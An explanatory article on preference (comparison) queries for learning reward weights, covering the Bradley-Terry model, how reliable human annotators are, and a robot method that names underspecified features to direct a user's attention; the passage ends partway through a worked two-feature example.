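# Explaining preference queries: does telling people which features to look at improve their answers?

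## What is a preference query, and what does it mean to explain one?

A preference query, also called a comparison query, asks a person which of two options is better. Engineers use these queries to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. For example, a robot arm might be learning to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby. The user watches two possible paths and clicks the better one. She doesn't have to state how many centimetres away from the laptop the mug should stay. After a series of these choices, a learning algorithm estimates what she cares about, and the robot can use that estimate to choose its paths.

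The method depends on her noticing what matters. If she is watching whether the mug stays level, she may miss how close it comes to the laptop, and her click then gives little information about how much that distance matters to her. A recent remedy is to show a short explanation before the query that names the feature the algorithm has estimated poorly and asks the user to attend to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tried this on the coffee task with 12 participants, but there are still few direct tests of the idea. Judging whether such a message helps takes care, because "better answers" can mean several things that do not always improve together.

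### Features, weights and choices

A feature is a measurable aspect of an option that may matter to the person. For the coffee task, Merker and colleagues used four relevant features: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the mug stays. They also included the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which should not matter. The algorithm measures each feature at every point along a path and adds up the results, which reduces the path to a short row of numbers. Designers may write the features by hand, train a model to find them, or get them from a language model given a description of the task. With any of these methods, a consideration missing from the feature list can have no weight, and no explanation can mention it.

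Reward weights are numbers for how much each feature counts in the person's judgement, and in which direction. A positive weight on distance to the laptop means that farther is better; a weight near zero means that she does not care. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products gives the linear reward of a path:

R(path) = w₁ × φ₁(path) + w₂ × φ₂(path) + …

Here φ₁ is the value of one feature, w₁ is its weight, and so on. As an invented example, suppose that only two features count, distance to the laptop with a weight of 1 and distance to the person with a weight of 2. Path A scores 3 for the laptop and 1 for the person, so its total is 3 + 2 = 5. Path B scores 2 for each, so its total is 2 + 4 = 6. B is better by 1 because distance to the person counts double.

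The weighted sum is a simplification because it gives every extra unit of clearance the same value. A user might stop worrying about the laptop once the mug is out of spilling range, and the sum fits that user poorly unless the designer builds the threshold into the feature. The sum is convenient because a few weights describe the whole judgement, and a few answers may be enough to estimate them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used the same form in *Asking Easy Questions* for a simulated car, a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a real robot reaching among obstacles.

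People do not always pick the higher-scoring option, so the algorithm also needs a preference model, a formula that turns reward weights into probabilities of each choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive "strength" and sets the chance of choosing an option to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if each strength is the exponential of the option's reward, the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's.

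P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. The user in the example would therefore choose B about 73 times in 100. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, but doubling all the weights raises the difference to 2 and the chance of B to 88%, so the size of the weights reflects how decisive she is. Their ratio reflects how much of one feature she would give up for another.

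The formula treats those 27 choices of A as noise. It doesn't separately model a user who picked A because she never looked at the person, so Merker and colleagues added an attention vector, which represents how strongly the learner assumes each feature influenced an answer.

### How many answers become a reward model

When a robot's choices are described by a handful of features, the algorithm can learn a user's weights by ordinary Bayesian updating. It starts with a range of candidate weights and a probability for each. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one who weights the laptop 1 and the person 2, as above, and one with the reverse weights. If the user clicks on B, the probability that they put the person first rises from 50% to 73%.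 The algorithm then picks another pair of paths and repeats the step. Participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues answered 15 questions for each of the two methods compared, and those in the coffee study answered ten for each task.

Training a language model takes far more comparisons. The reward model is a neural network that gives each text a single score, and training adjusts the network until the texts people chose score above the ones they rejected. This is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), with the Bradley-Terry formula giving the probabilities. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce texts that score well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 such comparisons, labelled by more than 6,400 people, and *HPSv3* (2025) used 1.17 million comparisons to train a reward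 model for images.

Costs have risen with the scale. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook gives a contract of about $500,000 as its example of a smaller purchase from a professional data vendor.

Whatever the scale, a single answer provides little information, because it records a choice without the reason for it. As Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS*, a person who prefers one stretch of robot movement to another does not reveal which moments made it better, and many different step-by-step scores fit the same choice. The same holds for features. A user might click B because they want the mug away from the person, or because they like it near the laptop. Explaining the query is attractive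 because the choice would be much less ambiguous if the algorithm's designer could count on the user having looked at one particular feature.

### Three messages that can accompany a query

An attention-directing explanation names the features to consider without saying which option is better. A purpose explanation gives the reason for the query. An answer-suggesting explanation gives or argues for a particular answer, as in "path B is safer because it keeps clear of the laptop".

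Real messages mix explaining a query's purpose with directing attention. In the coffee study, participants who received an explanation read that the robot "is uncertain about how to handle" the distance to the laptop, or to the person, and then "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The first sentence explains the purpose and the second directs attention. Every explained query had both, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The wording goes back to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where a similar statement of uncertainty introduced a request for new demonstrations rather than a comparison.

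A query can convey its purpose without an accompanying message. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a way of choosing questions so that the options reveal what the robot has learned so far. When questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people learned no more about its progress than they did from random questions.

Instructions to annotators loosely resemble these explanations, but they apply to a whole job rather than a single query. Wang and colleagues asked annotators comparing computer code to assess whether it had enough comments, which names a feature. They asked those comparing texts in other languages to penalise a response in the wrong language. This second instruction also fixes the direction of the feature's weight, so it determines the answer when two responses differ only in language. The annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language-model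 tools, which ruled out one easy source of suggested answers.

Whether an explanation directs attention or suggests an answer also depends on what the person already knows. Merker and colleagues told their participants at the start to keep the mug away from the laptop. Someone with that goal who is asked to focus on the distance to the laptop mainly has to see which path runs farther from it. The request more or less gives away the answer without naming an option. A user with no instructions would still have to decide whether she minds the mug being close to the laptop.

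### Four meanings of a better answer

The coffee study measured success against an assigned reward, a goal that experimenters give participants so that there is a known truth to score against. Assigned rewards are popular because it is hard to score answers against participants' own goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter has no direct access to what a person really wants, and that any attempt to infer it rests on assumptions about how that person decides. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), experimenters likewise taught participants a reward before collecting about 500 preferences in each condition.

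Even with an assigned reward, people's answers can be scored in two ways. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports the percentage of answers that match the known reward. Merker and colleagues measured reward recovery by taking the 20 paths that the learned weights ranked highest and checking how those paths scored under the assigned goals. Reward recovery can be good even when some answers are wrong. Both scores measure how well people apply someone else's goals, which may be easier or harder than applying their own.

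An answer can also be better in that the person would give it again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) checked this by bringing ten participants back after three days to judge the same pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. "Slightly better" answers were so unstable that only "much better" answers were used to test models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts such reversals into cases where the annotator had no real attitude, formed a preference while answering, was confused about the task, or had a real preference that had not yet settled. An explanation might help with confusion, but it is less clear whether it should help a person with no attitude form one.

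Agreement with other people is the usual measure in large annotation projects. *HPSv3* admitted annotators only if they agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and it trained only on pairs with very high agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, so the high agreement they report partly results from the filtering. Selecting for agreement is sensible for matters of fact, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may differ on matters of taste. It also notes that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, a mistake that many people could share.

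Finally, an answer may be better because it is more useful to the learning algorithm. Bıyık and colleagues measure this as information gain, which is how unsure the algorithm is about the coming answer minus how unsure it would be if it knew the person's weights. The subtraction lowers the score of questions that the person would find hard to answer. Suppose a robot's speed could lie anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but she cannot tell the two apart, so her answer is nearly random and the gain is close to zero. An older criterion that leaves out her uncertainty can even rate a choice between two identical paths as optimal.

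People's choices can be useful to an algorithm even when their judgement is poor. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a short-sighted or otherwise biased person can reveal more about a reward than a perfectly rational one, provided that the algorithm models the bias correctly. In their example, a driver who plans perfectly merges the same way whether or not he cares about speed, while a short-sighted driver tries to overtake only if he does, which reveals his preference. If the algorithm models the bias incorrectly, its estimate can be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

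The two coffee paths show that a message can lower accuracy without changing consistency. The assigned weights are again 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person, so B is the correct answer and an unprompted participant chooses it 73% of the time. Now suppose a message asks her to focus on the laptop, and she considers nothing else. Path A is ahead by 1 on the laptop, so she chooses A 73% of the time, and her accuracy against the assigned reward drops from 73% to 27%. The chance that two of her separate answers match stays at 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, and it is the same for two participants who share her weights and read the same message.

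The algorithm learns different things from her click on A depending on what it assumes she considered. If it assumes she considered only the laptop, the click is sound evidence that she wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but no evidence about the person. If it assumes she weighed both, the click shifts the odds to 73–27 in favour of her preferring to protect the laptop over the person beside it.

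## How reliable are people's answers when nothing is explained?

People who compare two options without any explanation often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Published rates of agreement between people range from about 56% to 77%, compared with 50% for random answers. People shown the same pair again pick the same option between two-thirds of the time and nearly always, depending largely on how close the options are. Neither figure shows why an answer went wrong. Telling people which features to look at is meant to help when they have overlooked one, so its value depends on how much of the unreliability comes from oversight rather than from slips, near-ties or real differences in taste.

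### Agreement between people

Earlier projects mostly reported how often two annotators chose the same option. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for chatbot replies and 60% for music. The chatbot figure comes from HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from the same collection, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

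People who want the same things can still give different answers. In the coffee example, two people with identical weights would give matching answers only about 61% of the time. Agreement near 60% could come from people who have the same goals but answer noisily, or from people who answer consistently but have different goals. Agreement also tends to be higher when most of the pairs are obvious than when most are close.

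Broukhim and colleagues also measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. Their 94 participants each rated pairs of chatbot responses to 20 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100, some by reading the responses and some by listening to them. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, was 0.24 for written responses, so about three-quarters of the variation in single ratings came from the raters or from chance. Averaging over k people raises the reliability to k × 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24), which is 0.56 for four people and 0.74 for nine.

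Pooled judgements can be even more consistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how much people like advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves, estimated overall preferences from each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97 across halves.

Averaging across people doesn't help a robot that has only one user. It also doesn't remove errors that most raters share. Broukhim and colleagues compared the readers' favourite with the listeners' favourite for each of their 100 prompts. Both groups received the same words, and each group's averages were fairly reliable, but the two groups agreed on the winner for only 53 prompts.

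### The same person asked twice

Asking the same person a question twice rules out disagreement between people as a cause of inconsistent answers. In the three-day repetition test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. Participants were judging replies to questions they had once asked a chatbot themselves, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

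In the most thorough repetition studies, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in up to five features, such as the years of life they stood to gain and the time they had waited. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to disguise the repetition.

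The researchers defined stability as the share of occasions on which a person gave their own more common answer, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Among the 52 people who answered enough questions, stability was at least 99% on three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike and 86–88% on three contested pairs. These scores are higher than the 68% above partly because of this definition. Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time gives the same answer on two random occasions only about 77% of the time.

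In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with eight features and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6–20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual choice, and the rate was higher when some features favored one option and some the other. These figures describe persistent and careful participants, since 1,410 people started and the analysis excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

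Numerical ratings can vary more than choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched PRISM, a large collection of rated chatbot conversations, for pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person. In 20% of those pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. However, a change in score doesn't necessarily reverse a comparison, because a person may give higher scores to everything on one day than on another and still prefer the same response.

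The same work sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the scores were far apart. It attributed 25 to the lack of any real attitude, 14 to preferences the annotator formed while answering, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. Those proportions describe only the conspicuous failures, and the researchers inferred the causes from each item's content, without asking the annotators.

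People can also give consistent answers individually while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is consistent with each person reliably applying their own standard, though the study measured judgments of similarity rather than preference.

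*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from household robots, asks each participant about 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time and gives more weight to the answers of consistent participants. This reduces the influence of careless answers without penalizing personal taste. However, someone who overlooks the same feature every time would also count as fully consistent.

### People may not notice that their answer has changed

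Wu tested another kind of unreliability, choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer. Psychologists first demonstrated it in 2005 by asking participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handing them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

In Wu's version, each participant compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of the choices, a new page showed participants one response, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. On four of those pages, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as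 "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swap. Only an explicit statement that the page showed the wrong response counted as detection, but 40% of participants showed some awareness. Some wrote justifications that fitted the response they had originally chosen. The swap also came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original answer was wrong. But it casts doubt on asking people afterwards why they made a choice, because if someone can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, their account of which features they considered is weak evidence.

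### Accuracy when there is a right answer

Accuracy is harder to measure, because there is rarely a right answer to compare with unless the experimenter has assigned a reward. The closest substitute in many studies is an attention check with an obvious answer. Broukhim and colleagues began with a choice between a coherent response and a nonsensical one, and 12 of their 106 recruits failed. Since almost any set of goals favours the coherent response, this 11% failure rate is a rough measure of inattention or misunderstanding at the start of a task, but it is weak evidence about accuracy on harder pairs.

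Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared human labels with written principles instead. They took 21 principles for chatbots, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. They looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. Human labels went against this consensus in 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

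Some of these departures, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary, may not be errors. The annotators had not worked from the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle required. When two other language models took the annotators' place on the HH-RLHF pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3's 15.6%. Part of the annotators' rate may therefore come from how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

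### Slips, near-ties and real disagreement

A slip is an answer that the person would correct if given the chance, such as a click on the wrong side of the screen. Boerstler and colleagues gave people that chance by asking them to confirm each choice. People changed their choice less than 2% of the time, even on the contested pairs, where 12–14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Haste doesn't explain the rest of these answers either, since people took a median of 8 seconds over them, compared with 6 to 7 seconds over pairs in general.

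The researchers estimated each person's weights from all their answers and used them to score the patients in the repeated pairs. On contested pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). The number of differing features mattered less. Answers to one pair were 99% stable even though the patients differed on all five features, because most of the differences favoured the same patient.

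An explanation can't help much when the options are almost equally good by the person's own standards. Looking harder will only confirm the near-tie, and either answer leaves them about equally well off. But errors on close pairs can still harm a learning algorithm. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training a small reward model. The model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs when the reversed labels belonged to the clearest pairs, and on 40% when they belonged to the closest pairs.

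Real disagreement needs different handling, because the standard preference model assumes that all annotators share one set of weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review (not the textbook with the same main title), describes a common fix that gives each annotator a reliability number. This number usually multiplies the difference in reward, so a value near zero means random answers and a large value means near-certain choices. The fix accounts for careless annotators, but it cannot represent someone who cares about different things or who misses one feature while judging the others well.

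Boerstler and colleagues' data give an idea of how much people's standards differ. They fitted a simple model to each person's answers and checked how often pairs of models predicted the same choice. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 83% of the time on average, against 78% for models of different people. Models fitted to a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule without error agreed 89% of the time, so part of the apparent instability comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

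Survey researchers have long separated these problems. Course material from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) applies their checklist to data labelling: whether a label reflects the intended concept, how much it depends on the annotator, who does the labelling and which items they see. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer the same way every time, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding, though a clearer definition might.

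The work found that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This counts against one objection to this survey view, that most inconsistency is inattention and better screening would remove it. The work also found that in PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated content as 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Dropping the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Screening can therefore change the overall ratings as well as reduce noise, and the consistent minority may not represent everyone else.

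### Overlooked features

Economists say that people who ignore a feature when choosing show "attribute non-attendance". They find it in discrete choice experiments, which are surveys where people choose between options such as train journeys that differ in price, duration and comfort. The usual analysis assumes that people weigh every attribute, which is false for someone who decides on price and duration alone.

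Researchers mainly look for non-attendance by asking people which attributes they ignored, tracking their eyes, or fitting a model to their choices to estimate what share of them give an attribute exactly zero weight. These methods often disagree, since people may respond to an attribute they claim to have ignored, or look at one without using it. Estimates of how common non-attendance is vary with the method and the attribute, and no single rate can be assumed to apply to a person watching robot paths.

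When a user sometimes overlooks a feature, the algorithm underestimates how much she cares about it. Suppose her true weight on distance to the laptop is 1, but she overlooks the laptop half the time. She sees two paths that differ only in that distance, by 1. She picks the better path 73% of the time when she notices the laptop and 50% of the time when she doesn't. Overall she picks it about 62% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.47 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If she never overlooks the person, whose true weight is 2, the estimated weight on distance to the person will be more than four times the weight on distance to the laptop, when the real ratio is two to one. Economists face the same problem when people ignore price. The estimated weight on price shrinks, so people seem willing to pay more for everything else.

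A low estimated weight is ambiguous, because a person who doesn't care about the laptop chooses in the same way as one who never looks at it. The kidney studies have this ambiguity. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight features influenced a person's choices in each session. They summarised the result as an entropy, which is zero if one feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. For some participants the entropy fell over time, meaning their choices came to depend on fewer features. They might have been tired, or they might have decided on reflection that some features were irrelevant.

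Keswani and colleagues also found that people whose choices drew on more features gave less stable answers. Ignoring features may make a person look more reliable, since a simple rule is easy to repeat. A test of consistency alone would favour a user who looks only at the mug's angle and ignores the laptop.

In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning aloud about kidney allocation. Two changed their minds about a patient's dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to see weekly working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. These people may have overlooked something they already cared about, or the conversation may have created the concern. This difference matters for preference queries because an explanation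 is meant to reveal weights the user already has.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Before anyone tried explaining queries, robotics researchers addressed unreliable answers by changing the questions. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot ask the question with the highest expected information gain.

The coffee example shows how this favours easy questions. Suppose again that the algorithm considers two users equally likely, one with weights of 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person, and one with the reverse. Path A is ahead by 1 on distance to the laptop, and B is ahead by 1 on distance to the person. The algorithm's uncertainty about the click is one bit, the same as for a coin flip. Either user would pick her better path only 73% of the time, so 0.84 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the algorithm knew her weights, and the gain is 0.16 bits. If each path is ahead by 3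 instead, either user picks her better path 95% of the time, and the gain rises to 0.72 bits, more than four times as much.

Bıyık and colleagues counted wrong answers among simulated users on four robot tasks. With their method, the average user gave about three wrong answers, compared with five or six under an older criterion. Adding an "about equal" button cut the number to between one and two. The real participants, 15 in the computer simulations and 12 with a physical robot, found the new method's questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

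These human results concern ease and satisfaction, since nobody knew the participants' true weights. The participants also had some help. To encourage consistency, the researchers asked them to rank the features, described in plain language, so everyone had read a list of things to consider before the first question.

A further refinement comes close to directing attention without words. Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a penalty and had the robot stop asking once the penalty for the best remaining question exceeded that question's value. In one version, the penalty is low when the options differ much more on one feature than on any other, on the theory that such questions are easier to interpret. They tested this version only on simulated users.

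Choosing easier questions helps most with near-ties, but the method assumes that the user considers every feature. In the wider coffee comparison, suppose the user cares twice as much about the person as about the laptop but overlooks the person entirely. Unless the larger gap makes her notice the person, she picks the wrong path 95% of the time instead of 73%. The algorithm treats her click as a confident answer to an easy question and shifts its odds to 95–5 in favour of the wrong weights.

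## How does a robot choose which features to name, and how does it use the answer?

Naming a feature that the user never looks at might help where choosing easier questions doesn't, but the robot first has to work out which feature she is overlooking. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues assume that the user has already demonstrated the task a few times, for example by guiding the robot's arm. The robot looks for features that the demonstrations left unclear and corrects its starting belief about the reward weights. It then picks pairs of paths that should settle the unclear weights, and asks the user to focus on those features when she chooses between them.

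### Finding the features that demonstrations left unclear

The detection method comes from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which Merker and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. It assumes that people handle a feature consistently when they pay attention to it. Suppose a user gives five demonstrations in which the mug passes the laptop at 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 centimetres and the person at 20, 35, 45, 55 and 70. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 2.5 for the laptop and 362.5 for the person. The user seems to have controlled the mug's distance from the laptop but not its distance from the person.

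A raw variance is hard to interpret because features have different units and natural ranges. A variance that is high for the tilt of a mug may be ordinary for a distance. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of attended features (16 combinations for four features). Each demonstrator gave 20 demonstrations. The researchers drew ten of these at random, calculated the variance of each feature, and repeated this 500 times. This gave two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for demonstrators who ignored it. A chi-squared curve, a standard shape for variances, fitted each distribution well enough to be used in its place.

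The robot then compares possible sets of neglected features. For each set, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances, using the "ignored" curve for features in the set and the "attended" curve for the rest.

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance₁ | status₁) × P(variance₂ | status₂) × …

Suppose the variance for the person is 20 times more probable if the user ignored the person, and the variance for the laptop is 10 times more probable if she attended to the laptop. If all four possible sets of ignored features were equally likely beforehand, "only the person" gets a relative score of 200, "both" gets 20, "neither" gets 10 and "only the laptop" gets 1. The robot picks "only the person", which has a probability of 200/231, or 87%.

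Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the variances are independent given what the user attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. If a person sits beside the laptop, a user who steers the robot around the laptop also keeps it at a steady distance from the person. That distance may then look well taught even if the user never thought about it. The method also assumes that the user either attends to a feature fully or not at all, and that this doesn't change during the session.

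People can demonstrate a feature well even when they ignore it. In the simulated coffee task, demonstrators who ignored the height above the table but attended to the other three features often kept to a good height anyway. The robot already behaved well before any further teaching, so asking about height could improve its behaviour only a little.

Variance also can't show whether the user overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it, since both produce a wide spread. In the robot's formula for demonstrations, each feature's weight appears only multiplied by the attention the feature received, so when attention is zero, every possible weight fits the demonstrations equally well. Asking the user to look at the feature is meant to narrow down its weight. If she looks at the distance to the person and her choices still don't depend on it, the weight is probably close to zero.

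### Removing features that don't matter

Irrelevant features also vary widely. For example, nobody controls how far the mug passes from a fork, so a test based on variance alone would flag the fork and waste the user's attention. Each extra feature also slows the comparison by doubling the number of possible sets. The coffee scene has 16 sets with its four relevant features and 256 with all eight.

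Merker and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove these features. For each feature, they give the model a description of the task and the full feature list, and ask whether a typical person would consider that feature necessary. They ask ten times and take the majority vote. They instruct the model to answer yes only if ignoring the feature "would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to count unclear cases as irrelevant.

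This works well when the user's concerns are ordinary. But the prompt contains nothing about the individual user, so if the bowl on the table is her grandmother's, the model has no information showing that it matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language models in a related way but allows more for individual wishes. Its model uses a person's instruction and a demonstration to mark which parts of the scene are irrelevant to the instruction. The learner then has to give the same reward when only those parts change.

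### Building the informed prior

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard way to combine demonstrations with preference queries. The robot forms its starting belief about the weights from demonstrations, then refines it with queries. A demonstration gives a rough picture of everything at once, while a comparison of two options provides at most one bit of information but can isolate a detail. The researchers also proved that it is more informative to collect the demonstrations first. They limit the weights so that their squares add up to at most 1.

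The weakness of this method is that it treats the demonstrations as equally reliable for every feature. If a user paid no attention to the person nearby and her paths happened to pass close to them, the robot initially infers that she likes the mug near people, and its first few queries go towards correcting that mistake.

The informed prior removes that mistake before the first query. The robot draws many sets of weights that fit the demonstrations and summarises them with a Gaussian, or bell curve. The Gaussian gives each weight a best guess and a precision, which is high when the plausible values lie close to the guess. The robot then adjusts the Gaussian using what it has learned about each feature.

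| Status of the feature | Example | Best guess for the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations | Same as in the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | 0 | 0, so all allowed values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | 0 | High, in proportion to the language model's votes |

The weights for the person and the apple both start with a best guess of 0, but an answer can easily change the first and barely changes the second. The edits also remove any statistical links between the three groups, so an error about the person no longer distorts the estimate for the laptop.

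For an irrelevant feature, the precision is the share of votes that called it irrelevant, multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught features. If that median is 50, a unanimous vote gives a precision of 50, and a vote of six to four gives 30. The weight's typical deviation from zero is then 0.14 after the unanimous vote and 0.18 after the close one, so a feature that split the language model's votes is held almost as close to zero as one with a unanimous vote.

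### Choosing the pair of options

The robot now picks a question with the information-gain rule from the 2019 work by Bıyık and colleagues. It samples possible weights from its current belief and calculates how a person with each set of weights would answer each candidate question. The best questions are ones that people with different weights would answer differently, and each with fair certainty. The robot needs no separate instruction to ask about the underspecified features, because the sampled weights still vary much only for those features.

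For example, suppose the robot is sure the weight for distance to the laptop is 0.6, and thinks the weight for distance to the person is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. Two paths that differ only in distance to the laptop would get the same answer either way, so the gain is zero. Two paths that differ only in distance to the person, by 3, give a gain of 0.59 bits.

Differences on the well-taught feature reduce how much the robot learns from an answer. Suppose the path that is ahead by 3 on distance to the person is also ahead by 4 on distance to the laptop. The user will probably pick that path if she wants the mug away from the person, but if she wants it close, she is equally likely to pick either path, and the information gain falls to 0.28 bits. When the robot assumes that she is looking at every feature, the rule therefore tends to favour pairs of paths that are roughly even on the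 features it has already learned well.

Computing the best sequence of questions is intractable, so the robot chooses one question at a time and updates its belief after each answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with about three times as many questions, this method gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence. The proof depends on the preference model being correct, so the guarantee doesn't apply if people attend to different features from those the model assumes.

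### Naming the features and setting the attention vector

After choosing a question, the robot shows an explanation that names the underspecified features and asks the user to focus on them. The explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answer. Merker and colleagues add an attention value, β, to each feature in the preference model.

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + …))

Here w₁ is the weight of a feature, d₁ is how far A exceeds B on it, and β₁ is how much the robot assumes the feature influenced the choice. The list of β values is the attention vector. Without an explanation, the robot gives every feature the same positive β value, and a value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. With an explanation, the named features keep that value and the others get zero, so the robot ignores those other features when it interprets the choice.

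The robot sets these values before the user answers, assuming she will do as the message asks, rather than estimating them from her behaviour. The researchers' earlier method for demonstrations was a little less strict, because it gave the unnamed features a low value that they tuned on simulated people.

The idea that only some features count in a given comparison is older. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, proposed a formula in which people compare two items only on the features where the items differ most. One of their datasets asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. Everyone chose district A over B, and 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. Under the ordinary formula, people should choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B. The researchers explain the result by saying that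 A's shape differs obviously from the others on one feature, while B and C look so similar that people have to consider every feature.

Bower and Balzano's model predicted people's rankings of districts better than the ordinary formula in six of seven test sets. On a second dataset, of shoes, the two did about equally well. So real choices sometimes depend on a subset of features, but this doesn't always matter for prediction. Bower and Balzano guess the subset from the options, while Merker and colleagues try to control it with an instruction.

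### A two-feature example

Suppose a user's weights are 0.6 for distance to the laptop and 0.8 for distance to the person. Option A's value is 2 higher than option B's for the laptop feature and 1 lower for the person feature. Every feature she attends to has a β of 1.

If she attends to both features, A's advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and she chooses A 60% of the time. If she attends only to the person, the advantage is −0.8, and she chooses A 31% of the time, so her usual answer changes even though her values are the same.

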